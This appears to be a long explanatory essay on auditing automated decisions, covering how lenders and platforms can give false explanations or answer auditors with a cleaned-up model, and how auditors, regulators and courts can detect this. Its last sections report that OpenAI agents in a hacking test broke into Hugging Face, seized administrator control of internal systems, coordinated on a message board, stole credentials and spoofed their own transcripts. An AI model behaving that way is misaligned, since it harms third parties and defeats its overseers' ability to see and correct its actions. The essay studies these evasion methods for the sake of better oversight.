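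A bank that gives true amounts and chooses only which input to mention can give itself away after a few letters if its model is simple. It can prevent this by rounding the amounts, using a more complicated model or leaving the amounts out. The short lists of reasons that American lenders send contain no amounts.

When the letters give no amounts, applicants can compare little except the decisions. Testing every possible applicant would reveal whether a model uses a forbidden input, because a model that does always has an incoherent pair. But 20 yes-or-no inputs already make more than a million possible applicants.

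The number of pairs an auditor needs depends on the values she tries. When Le Merrer and Trédan swapped one forbidden input between real applicants in the German Credit data, an average of about 1.5% of decisions changed, with a range of 0.27% to 2.27% depending on the input. When they picked a value at random from the input's whole range, such as any age from 18 to 100, 8.09% of decisions changed. At that higher rate, 36 pairs give a 95% chance of finding a contradiction, compared with about 205 at the average rate for swaps between real applicants. But a provider may recognise artificial profiles, and could then block the tester or, like the models of Slack and colleagues, give those profiles harmless decisions.

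Contradictions are rare mainly when the discrimination is slight. Le Merrer and Trédan relate their problem to the "80 percent rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which a procedure is suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. Suppose a model approves half of a set of applicants when the auditor enters them as members of one group, but 40% when she enters the same people as members of another. At least one pair in ten must then be incoherent, and she would have a 95% chance of finding one by testing 29 pairs.

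### How many letters it takes to judge the explanations

The theorems of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show how the number of letters that an auditor needs depends on the accuracy she wants. In their notation, the explanation of a decision about applicant $x$ is a pair $(R_x, g_x)$, where $g_x$ is the simple rule and $R_x$ is the *local region* in which it is supposed to match the model $f$. The *local loss* is the share of real applicants in the region for whom the rule is wrong:

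$$L(x) = \Pr\left[\,g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\,\right]$$

The auditor decides how much error $\gamma$ to tolerate, for example 10%. The *explainability loss* is the share of all applicants whose explanations reach or exceed it:

$$L_\gamma = \Pr\left[\,L(x) \ge \gamma\,\right]$$

Finally, the *locality* $\lambda$ is the share of the population in the smallest region.

The auditor estimates $L_\gamma$ from the decisions and letters of $n$ random applicants. She allows a tolerance of $\epsilon_1$ in the threshold $\gamma$, as a proportion of it, and $\epsilon_2$ in the estimate itself. Let $\epsilon$ be the larger of the two. Theorem 4.1 says that whatever method she uses, there are a model and a set of explanations that she will misjudge at least one time in three if

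$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. The theorem needs small tolerances and some mild assumptions about the data. It doesn't give the constants, so it shows how the task grows as regions shrink rather than the number of letters for a particular bank. It is also a worst case, and other models and explanations may be easier to audit.

Theorem 4.2 gives a method that works, which uses half of the applicants to test the explanations given to the other half. Apart from constants and logarithms, it needs at most

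$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\epsilon_1^2}$$

applicants. For small tolerances, both bounds grow roughly as $1/\lambda$, because the auditor can test an explanation only on people inside its region. The table shows how many she can expect to find there.

| Share of the population in the region | Neighbours among 10,000 applicants | Neighbours among 1 million |
|---|---|---|
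| 10% | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 100 |
| One in a billion | 0.00001 | 0.001 |

Combining the evidence from many regions helps a little. There are nearly a trillion ways to pair one of a million letters with another applicant, so if every region covers one person in a billion, there will be about 1,000 cases in which one applicant falls inside another's region. If the bank had made up its explanations at random, about half of these cases would fail the check, and the auditor would know that something was badly wrong. With 10,000 letters, she would probably find no such cases.

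But she can't estimate the explainability loss from a single neighbour per region. Suppose every explanation from one bank is wrong about 10% of its region. At another bank, half of the explanations are perfect and the other half are wrong about 20%. If she tolerates 15%, the explainability loss is zero at the first bank and 50% at the second, yet a tenth of her comparisons will fail at both. She needs several neighbours in the same region to tell the banks apart. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct cases in which fewer than about $1/\epsilon$ neighbours give her no information.

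The regions as small as one in a billion come from an example they constructed, but they expect similar problems with explanations of images. They accept that an auditor can check anchors for tabular data with few inputs, since anchors are designed to cover as many people as possible. An auditor might therefore be able to check a lender that used anchors from its letters alone, but might not be able to do so if the lender used LIME with a narrow setting.

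### When the auditor chooses the applicants

Both theorems depend on the auditor receiving random applicants. If she can submit invented applicants from inside a region, she can check its explanation however small the region is. She could pick 400 letters at random and submit 200 invented applicants from the region of each, which takes 80,000 queries. Testing 200 applicants per region, she would seldom mistake an explanation that is wrong for 15% of its region for one that is wrong for 5%. The 400 letters would let her estimate the share of bad explanations to within about five percentage points. If she had to wait for random applicants, she would need about 200 billion to find 200 in a region that covers one person in a billion.

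However, she has to know which region the explanation covers. An anchor defines its region, but LIME only gives less weight to people further from the applicant and sets no boundary for the explanation. The bank would have to commit to a boundary before she could test a LIME explanation.

An auditor can invent as many applicants as she needs, but local loss is measured on real applicants, so the invented ones must resemble the real people in the region. This is feasible for a region with thousands of customers. If a region covers one person in a billion, nobody has enough data to say what a typical applicant there looks like, and the auditor would be testing the model on people who may not exist. Slack and colleagues built models that behaved well on just such people.

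An explanation can be perfectly accurate and still incomplete. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that it can match the model locally and still mislead. "We refuse people who earn less than 45,000 euros" is true of everybody in Mr Smith's district, so its local loss is zero. But if the bank has to say where the rule applies, it must mention the district. If it claims that the rule applies to the whole country, one person elsewhere who earns 40,000 and was given a loan refutes it. An auditor who can set the form of the letters should therefore require each one to say in words who is covered. The bank could still describe the region through something that correlates with the district, such as the nearest branch, but that would at least give the auditor something to investigate.

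### What each kind of access can establish

The table assumes that the bank's answers and records are genuine.

| What the auditor has | What she can prove | What she can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| One letter | That it misstates the applicant's own details or result | Almost any falsehood or omission about the model |
| Many letters and decisions | That the letters contradict one another, or that approval rates differ between groups | False explanations whose regions contain nobody else |
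| Query access | That a definite claim about the model is false | That the bank had a more revealing explanation and withheld it |
| Full access, including the stated procedure | That the bank broke its procedure | That it chose the procedure after seeing the results |

The evidence favours Bordt and colleagues on omissions. A letter that leaves out the postal district is not good evidence that the model ignores it, whatever level of access the auditor has. The case for using explanations as evidence is stronger when the bank states a definite rule, because an auditor with query access can test it.

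More access to the model does little to help an auditor detect a criterion that the bank chose after a refusal, because the model contains no record of when the bank chose it. To detect this, the auditor needs a criterion that the bank registered before the first refusal.

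## Whether auditors can rely on their own tests

Bordt and colleagues advise the auditor to ignore the bank's explanations and test its decisions. But the bank also supplies the answers to her tests, and it has the same reason to misstate them.

### Answers prepared for the auditor

Suppose the regulator makes Mr Smith's bank open an *audit interface*, a channel through which the auditor can submit applications. The bank connects it to a copy of its model that leaves out the 15-point deduction. The auditor submits pairs of applications that differ only in the address, and both applications in each pair get the same decision. She concludes that the bank ignores addresses, but the bank is still using the original model to refuse customers.

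A bank can behave differently during an audit only if it can tell the audit from ordinary business, which is usually easy. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues note in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) that regulators currently have to announce their audits in advance. If auditors have their own interface, the bank also knows that any query made through it is part of an audit.

A company can also answer truthfully but clean up whatever the auditor is about to look at. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* describes a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's searchable library of advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements it found. This made the library look clean without the expense of checking advertisements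 systematically.

A company is most tempted to behave differently during an audit when the auditor's standard conflicts with how the company makes money. Le Merrer's slides *Antagonistic audits of AIs* give the example of recommendation systems that companies build to maximise viewing time. These companies may lose viewers if they meet an auditor's diversity standard all year, but almost none if they meet it only during the audit. Le Merrer concludes that some audits by query might work "provided the platform collaborates".

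### How few answers the bank has to change

Suppose the auditor submits 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups, and tolerates a gap of up to 5 percentage points between their approval rates. The bank's real model approves 100 applicants from the first group and 80 from the second, a gap of 10 points. If the bank reports ten of the second group's refusals as approvals, the gap falls to 5 points and the bank passes.

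For a true gap $d$, a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and $n_{\min}$ applications from the smaller group, *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* proves that the number of answers the bank has to change is at least

$$m = \left\lceil (|d| - \varepsilon)\, n_{\min} \right\rceil$$

In this example, the bank would have to change 10 of its 400 answers, or 2.5%, to fool the audit. Submitting more applications doesn't make the audit harder to fool, because the share stays the same. An audit with groups of unequal size is easier to fool. With 360 applications from the first group and 40 from the second, the bank would have to change only two answers.

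The auditor can catch the bank if she already knows its real decisions on some of the applications. If she knows $k$ of them, and each has a chance $q$ of going unrecognised by the bank, the probability that she finds at least one false answer is roughly

$$1 - \left(1 - q\,\frac{m}{n}\right)^{k}$$

where $n$ is the total number of applications. If the bank recognises none of them, 20 known decisions give her a 40% chance, 50 give her 72%, and she needs 119 for 95%. If it recognises half and answers those truthfully, she needs twice as many.

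If the auditor uses only genuine decisions, she might need several hundred from each group to measure the gap. Far fewer can show whether the bank's answers are honest, and if they are, she can use them to measure the gap.

### What private knowledge of the task can reveal

An auditor who has no record of the genuine decisions may still know what sensible decisions would look like. For example, she might have records of which past borrowers repaid their loans. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* examines how far such knowledge can expose false answers.

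Let $h_p$ be the model that customers get and $h_m$ the one that answers the auditor. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of models with no gap between the groups, and $\mathcal{H}_a$ is the set of models that the auditor would consider plausible for this task. She asks two questions:

$$h_m \in \mathcal{F}\,? \qquad\qquad h_m \in \mathcal{H}_a\,?$$

If the answers look fair but implausible, the auditor concludes that the bank has manipulated them. The researchers assume that the bank's real model is always plausible, so she never accuses an honest bank. They also assume that at least one plausible model is fair, since otherwise she would know without an audit that the bank's model was unfair.

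Under these assumptions, a bank can always pass an audit that relies on public data. If the bank knows what the auditor considers plausible, it can look for a model that is both plausible and fair, and by assumption one always exists. For example, if the bank knows she will compare its answers with a published set of loan records, it can train a fair model that does well on those records and use it only to answer her.

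She does better with a private dataset $D_a$ of cases whose outcomes she knows. She accepts answers as plausible if their error on it is below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{H}_a = \{\, h : L(h, D_a) < \tau \,\}$$

A bank that can't see the dataset does best by starting from its real answers and changing as few as possible to close the gap. Researchers have developed methods of doing this to repair unfair models, and Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and their co-authors used four of them as attacks.

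The auditor's chance of detecting the manipulation depends on the distance $\delta$ between the true outcomes and the nearest fair set of answers. If both groups repaid at the same rate in her data, $\delta$ is zero, and in the paper's model she has no chance, because answers without a gap are close to what an accurate model would give. If repayment rates differed a lot, the bank can look fair only by making many mistakes. She is certain to detect the manipulation if she sets $\tau$ equal to $\delta$, but she would then reject almost any answers without a gap, even from a bank whose model really was fair.

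In the example of the 400 applications, suppose the bank's real model is wrong 15% of the time. If the ten answers it changes were all correct, its error rate rises to 17.5%. If honest lenders have error rates between 12% and 18%, the auditor can't set the limit $\tau$ below 18% without accusing some of them, so the bank passes however many applications she submits. A large enough audit would expose the bank if honest lenders all fell between 14.5% and 15.5%.

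The experiments show the same difference between tasks. In one dataset, models used census records from Minnesota to predict who had a job, with fairness measured by race. In the other, models used photographs of celebrities to predict attributes such as whether the person was smiling, with fairness measured by gender. On both datasets, the simulated platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points, which was almost all of their models' unfairness in most cases.

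The researchers then increased the audit from 100 cases to 5,000. They set the limit at the error rate of the best model they had trained, which is strict because an honest platform with a slightly worse model could exceed it. The gap a platform could hide shrank to zero only for smiling, an easy attribute to predict, on which different models have similar error rates. For the other photographic attribute and both census models, a platform could still hide some unfairness even in the largest audits.

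Lending probably resembles the harder tasks, because repayment depends on events that nobody can foresee from an application. The auditor's records also contain no outcomes for people every lender refused, so she can't tell whether refusing them was a mistake.

### Hiding the questions

The auditor can also prevent the bank from learning which answers she reads. In the protocol from *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits*, she and the bank agree on a large pool of applications, and the bank fixes its answers to all of them. She then reads a random selection by *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for reading entries in a database without its owner learning which ones.

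The bank now has to make the whole pool look fair, with a safety margin because a random selection may show a larger gap than the pool does. The paper calculates the effect on the COMPAS data on repeat offending, assuming a provider wants to hide half of its racial gap. In an ordinary audit, the provider changes 39 of 1,389 answers, and an auditor with 50 known cases catches the provider 68% of the time. With the hidden selection, the provider changes 156 of 2,778 answers, which removes the gap completely, and the auditor catches the provider 90% of the time.

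These figures come from the formulas, and the provider may need fewer than 156 changes, so the real improvement could be smaller. Neither version works well when one group is small. On a hate speech dataset where the smaller group made up 8% of the pool, with 50 known cases, the detection rate was 1.5% in the ordinary audit and 2.8% with the hidden selection.

The retrieval takes under four seconds per query on the largest database the researchers timed. But the bank knows the entire pool belongs to an audit and can answer all of it with the harmless copy. The auditor therefore still needs known cases from outside the interface.

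### Comparing the audit interface with what users receive

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proposes getting those cases from the service that ordinary users see. The auditor poses as an ordinary user, by changing her internet address and imitating normal behaviour, and compares the decisions she collects with the answers on the audit interface.

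Even an honest company will produce some mismatches. A recruitment firm's audit interface might have a field for gender while its public website accepts only CVs, so the auditor has to guess gender from first names. She needs to know how many mismatches to expect from wrong guesses like these. Suppose 5% of comparisons produce a mismatch at an honest bank, and the bank under audit falsifies 10% of its answers. In 100 comparisons, she should expect five mismatches from the honest bank and about 14 from the dishonest one. If she accuses a bank whenever she finds ten or more, she will wrongly accuse the honest bank about 3% of the time and catch the dishonest one about 91% of the time.

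She has to estimate the 5% without the bank's help. If the bank convinces her that technical problems spoil 14% of comparisons, its false answers will produce the number of mismatches she expects. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and their co-authors prove that a platform with this influence can always escape detection. They compare this danger with that of a company influencing its financial auditor.

In a test of the method on census income data, a simulated platform approved women at 24% of the rate for men. To appear fair, it had to change about 32% of women's refusals to approvals on the audit interface. An auditor who guessed gender from names with 94.2% accuracy detected the changes 70% of the time, using 127 of her 750 queries for the comparison.

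Real interfaces differ from the public service in more irregular ways. *TikTok's Research API* (Entrena-Serrano, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) tested the official interface that the video platform TikTok offers researchers, using about 260,000 videos from records that users had donated. About one in eight of the videos was public but unavailable through the interface, even after repeated requests. These included some of TikTok's own announcements and almost 10,000 advertisements.

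The researchers had to use *scraping*, the automatic collection of data from the public website, to find out which videos were still public. Some videos were missing for documented or technical reasons. TikTok says that it excludes Canadian creators, and a request that included deleted videos could also fail to return public ones. About a fifth of the initially missing videos remained unexplained. The researchers did not accuse TikTok of wrongdoing, and a pattern like this would not justify doing so.

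The second source can be unrepresentative too. *WhichTok?* (Jeon, Moy and colleagues, 2026) compared TikTok's official interface with two scraping tools over a month. Hashtag and keyword searches returned substantially different videos, from different periods and with different levels of popularity. Only requests for a named user's videos gave consistent results. Comparing the two sources' results for the same application is therefore more reliable than comparing overall approval rates.

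Auditors can also use outside observation to test an explanation directly. Twitter had blamed a bug for making some users hard to find, and Le Merrer's slides describe a study of about 2.5 million accounts that tested this claim. If a bug had struck accounts independently at the observed average rate of about 2.3%, the affected accounts would have been spread fairly evenly. But 45% of the 703 accounts connected to one user were affected, which is practically impossible by chance. Twitter withdrew its post about the bug. However, the study refuted only the claim that a bug struck accounts independently, because a bug that spread between connected accounts could also have produced this result.

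### What each independent source takes on trust

| Source | Main cost | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sampling | Convincing identities, staff time, possible breach of the site's terms | That the company doesn't recognise her |
| Data donated by users | Recruiting people and protecting their privacy | That donors resemble other users and their records are genuine |
| Logs of real decisions | Legal power to demand them, secure storage | That the logs are complete and unaltered |
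| Access to the model | Experts, computers, protection of trade secrets | That customers get the same model, with the same rules around it |

Covert sampling suits a website that anybody can join. A lender checks identity documents and credit records, so an auditor can't easily invent two borrowers who differ only in their address. She would need volunteers with real documents and credit histories.

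If a bank gives the auditor a harmless copy of its model to test, she can catch it by submitting the file of a customer whose real decision she knows. Mr Smith was refused with an income of 35,000 euros, but the copy would approve him because it approves anybody who earns at least 30,000. A copy that required 45,000 euros from everybody would match his refusal but contradict the approval of a borrower in another district who earns 40,000. The bank could avoid both contradictions by looking up past customers and repeating the recorded decisions. To prevent that, the auditor could submit some volunteers' files before they apply for loans, although the bank might then recognise those volunteers and treat them well.

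Logs contain far more decisions than volunteers can supply. But *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) shows that a company that picks its own records can sometimes assemble a sample that looks both fair and representative, though this is harder with larger samples. The auditor should draw the sample herself or take the whole log. She can then look for alterations by checking that each donated letter matches an entry. Even with a genuine log, she can't tell what would have happened to Mr Smith at another address.

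If the auditor has the model, she can run that test on her own computer, where the bank can't see her questions. A cryptographic commitment can show that the bank used this model for its real decisions. But other software or staff at the bank may override the score, so she also needs the rules for those overrides.

The bank can also replace the model after the audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* considers a platform that may switch to any model that would give the auditor the same answers. Le Merrer warns that a sufficiently flexible model may fit any set of audit answers and still treat everyone else differently. A single audit is therefore weak evidence about next year's decisions unless the commitment continues or the auditor keeps checking.

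### When answers are better evidence than explanations

When an auditor tests a bank's decisions, she has to trust its answers instead of its explanation. This is an improvement if she can compare some of the answers with real decisions that the bank can't identify in advance. A bank that misreports a decision has made a false statement, which it didn't do in its letter to Mr Smith. One unexplained contradiction also gives her reason to doubt all the other answers, so checking against a few real decisions can protect a large audit from false answers.

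The improvement mostly disappears if the auditor sees everything through an interface that the bank reserves for auditors. The letters may then be better evidence than the answers, because they at least concern real customers and the bank sent them before it knew what she would ask.

The scheme by Zhang and colleagues, which penalises a bank for misreporting an input's influence, also depends on honest answers to the auditor's tests. If the bank reports that addresses have no influence and uses its harmless copy to answer the tests, the reported and measured influence agree and the bank is not penalised, even if the auditor chooses every test without regard to the report.

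## Whether auditors get access and false explanations carry a cost in practice

A regulator can sample a bank's decisions, or fine the bank for a false letter, only if the law gives her that power. EU law now gives people in Mr Smith's position a right to an explanation and lets an authority check whether it is true, though the authority usually acts only after someone complains. Outside checks on the companies that build the most capable AI models still depend mostly on what those companies agree to show.

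### The right to the reasons actually used

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on explanations of credit decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) when it refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. D&B went to court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect and did not have to disclose more than it already had.

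D&B told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. In October 2019 a federal court ruled against the company. The City Council of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that D&B had met its obligation, although the company had told CK nothing more since the ruling. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which saw clear signs that the explanation was false as well as short. According to D&B's information, CK had very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to pay 10 euros a month.

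The Vienna court's expert said D&B should disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this, D&B would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court asked the Court of Justice whether CK had a right to verify the explanation. It reasoned that without such a right, any company could supply incorrect information and the right to an explanation would be useless.

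The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that D&B "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because CK couldn't easily understand either. D&B can't use its system's complexity as a reason to refuse. The explanation must show her which of her personal data the system used. The judges added that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result.

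Mr Smith's bank might cite this last point to defend its letter about 10,000 euros. But the letter omits the model's use of his address, so it would probably fail the requirement about personal data. If the bank added a list of the data it had used, he would at least know to ask about the address. The Court didn't say which changes a company has to report when several would have reversed the decision, so the bank would keep much of the freedom that worries Bordt and colleagues. The bank would clearly break the rule if it explained a harmless second model, because it never applied that model to him.

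### Who examines a claimed trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. It could still decide that Mr Smith may not see the bank's points rule. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data.

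The ruling is less definite about false explanations. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority or court that receives the secret must also check that the company's explanation is accurate. The Court of Justice answered only that the authority or court must weigh the competing interests. It did say that D&B must explain why the result it gave CK differed from the real one, but the Court didn't give CK the list of other people's scores that the expert had proposed.

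The GDPR separately lets a data protection authority obtain all the information it needs from a company. An authority with D&B's formula and CK's data could recalculate her score and compare it with the explanation. This would be a much stronger check than any CK could do herself, but only if the authority had the staff and was willing to do it.

More than five years passed between the first court's decision and the Court of Justice's ruling, which sent the case back to Vienna. Few people would pursue a case over a refused phone contract for that long. The judgment records no penalty for the first explanation, so a company in D&B's position might reasonably conclude that a poor explanation would gain it several years' delay and cost it only some legal fees.

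### What a bad explanation can cost

Under Article 86 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, someone harmed by a decision also has the right to ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Most systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Unlike the GDPR right in CK's case, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person played a real part.

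Under the original Act, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The December 2027 date applies to systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties, but it covers only systems that count as high-risk under that chapter. A bank could therefore argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

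The table compares these rights with two American rules. The sums are legal maximums for breaches in general, not for false explanations specifically.

| Rule | Who explains | Who can check | Possible cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR right of access | The company that handles the data | Data protection authority, courts | Compensation, and a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
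| Article 86 of the AI Act | The organisation that used the system | National authorities | Penalties that each member state sets |
| US credit refusal notice | The lender | Federal agencies, courts | Actual damages, plus punitive damages of up to $10,000 for one applicant or $500,000 for a class |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | The employer, through a published audit summary | The city's consumer and worker protection department | Up to $1,500 per violation, counted daily |

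The difference between the first and third rows could change what Mr Smith's bank would do. The bank could save 2 million euros by concealing the postal rule. Suppose that if anyone discovers the rule, it has to pay the 2 million as compensation, plus a penalty. With a penalty of 20 million, concealment stops being profitable once the chance of discovery passes 2/22, or 9%. With the American maximum for a class, treating dollars and euros as equal, the chance has to pass 2/2.5, or 80%. Federal agencies can also impose penalties, which would lower the 80% threshold.

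An American applicant also has trouble discovering a false reason, because he has no model to test the lender's list of principal reasons against. He could learn more by suing, since a court can order the lender to produce its records, but he needs some grounds for suspicion first.

### A law that lets employers decide whether it applies

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor can't have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the company, but the employer or the tool's vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat chose and paid theirs before the reform.

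The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, and the city has interpreted these words narrowly. The tool's score must be the only factor in the decision, outweigh every other factor or override a human conclusion. Employers initially decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An employer without a report might have been breaking the law, but it might also not have used such a tool, or have decided that the law didn't cover it. The investigators couldn't tell these cases apart from outside, so they call the result null compliance rather than non-compliance.

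Employers with a biased tool can therefore hide among those with no tool, much as informed managers hide among uninformed ones in Dye's model. The city could make silence more informative simply by requiring every large employer to state whether it uses automated tools in hiring and, if it considers them exempt, why. A false statement would then be a definite claim that an inspector could refute.

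The city's own enforcement was not very thorough. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (New York State Comptroller, 2025) reported that the city reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Frontier AI developers explain whole systems rather than single decisions. In a risk report, the developer chooses the evidence and argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The report can influence whether people trust the company to release those models. Anthropic has had METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research organisation, review some of its reports.

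The first of these reviews was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that the risk of its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material, and METR agreed with the assessment. With both versions, a reviewer can judge whether the deleted passages would have changed a reader's mind. Similarly, Mr Smith's auditor would learn a lot from an earlier draft of his letter that mentioned the postal district.

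Anthropic wrote a similar report about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and METR reviewed two versions of it, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR considered the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places. METR published both reviews and explained how they differed, so outsiders could see that the report had changed while METR was examining it. METR (2026) said that it expected the public report to change along the lines of the March version, and that it would revise its review if the public version departed from this in ways that affected its opinion.

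The two organisations disagreed more in May 2026, over a section about the risk of AI automating research and development. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR (2026) reviewed the argument using unpublished material from Anthropic. In its updated review, METR (2026) doubted the survey evidence because its own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

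The second objection shows that a reviewer can find a gap in an argument by thinking about the subject, but a missing fact is harder to find. METR started from Anthropic's case and judged whether it held up, rather than building its own from the company's records. It therefore ran the risk that Zhang and colleagues found in checks that follow the report. Non-public documents reduce this risk, but Anthropic supplied those too.

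Reviews of this kind can come with tighter conditions. Before releasing an open model, gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as a malicious user might, and it had METR review the method of these experiments. METR (2025) published an account of the review in October 2025. METR had worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the public account. OpenAI also set guidelines for which recommendations were in scope. METR disclosed these terms at the top of its post, so readers could allow for them, but they couldn't know what METR might have written otherwise.

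### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident. The same day, METR published a separate investigation by two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research. Hugging Face had already published an account of what happened on its own servers.

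OpenAI's report contains facts that it might have preferred to leave out. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity on its research network, which staff traced to agents in an ExploitGym run. The agents were using a software store called Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the store, and OpenAI took it offline. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the events that led to the attack began the next day. The company concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

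Such admissions are good evidence. An outsider would have struggled to discover the alert of 27 June, so fear of exposure can't fully explain why OpenAI disclosed it. But a company can admit one embarrassing fact to make the rest of its account more believable, so the admissions don't establish that the report is complete.

OpenAI had less freedom to misdescribe the attack itself, because Hugging Face had its own records. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found Hugging Face's account more technical, with code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's had no code and didn't give the exact prompt its researchers had used. OpenAI didn't respond to her question about the prompt. The two companies' records also matched on stolen credentials. On 20 July OpenAI found some in files that its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed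 that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

### How METR discovered that its sample was incomplete

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the researchers began on 29 July with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each a record of one agent's actions and private reasoning. At their request, OpenAI added about 200 more and the full contents of the main message board. OpenAI had found these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face.

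To see how much was missing from the transcripts, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the researchers traced only three of those to an agent. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 such messages and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of agent activity.

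OpenAI then searched for agents that had used the board and collected nearly 1,200 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300 after allowing for overlap. When METR repeated its test, it could link 99 of 100 random messages to agents in the new set. With one miss in 100, the true share could be as low as about 95%, so the set was close to complete for agents that used the board. Some of their activity was still missing because some transcripts ended early or had gaps. METR estimates that it had a bit over 90% of what these agents did on the board.

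From the larger set, METR learned that agents had *spoofed* some of their own records, making a transcript show one command or result when something else had happened. An earlier search for deception had missed this. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained successful spoofing. All the cases METR found were small tests, and it saw no agent use the technique to hide a serious action.

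OpenAI doesn't seem to have been hiding the other transcripts, since it repeated METR's test and then supplied them. But it had earlier declined METR's request for broader data because collecting it would take substantial time. If METR had accepted the first selection, its analysis would have been honest but would have covered less than a third of the activity. The test worked because METR sampled from the message board instead of relying on the transcripts OpenAI had picked. An auditor who matches customers' letters against a bank's log is doing the same kind of check.

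### What METR took on OpenAI's word

METR couldn't search OpenAI's systems itself. It relied on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unredacted, though it saw no signs of redaction. OpenAI said that replacing the software store on 6 July had erased the earlier messages, and that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July. METR saw only one transcript from this period. It couldn't question the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

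The agreed questions also left out much of what OpenAI would be judged on. They covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions and worked together, and, in a question OpenAI added, whether the test had contributed to their behaviour. METR didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how OpenAI had investigated the incident or whether its planned fixes would help. It also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no part in checking it.

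The evidence for the 27 June alert and for the decision to let the run continue therefore comes from OpenAI's own account. OpenAI says it engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But it also describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist its outside lawyers, which is a different role from an auditor who reports to the public.

METR had another reason for caution. The transcripts were so long that it had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. In one case, an agent in the transcripts had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent description, and the agent analysing it didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR found no specific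 case of its analysing agents lying but says that it might have missed one. An auditor could reduce this risk by having another company's model repeat part of the analysis, if the audited party let her share the data with that model.

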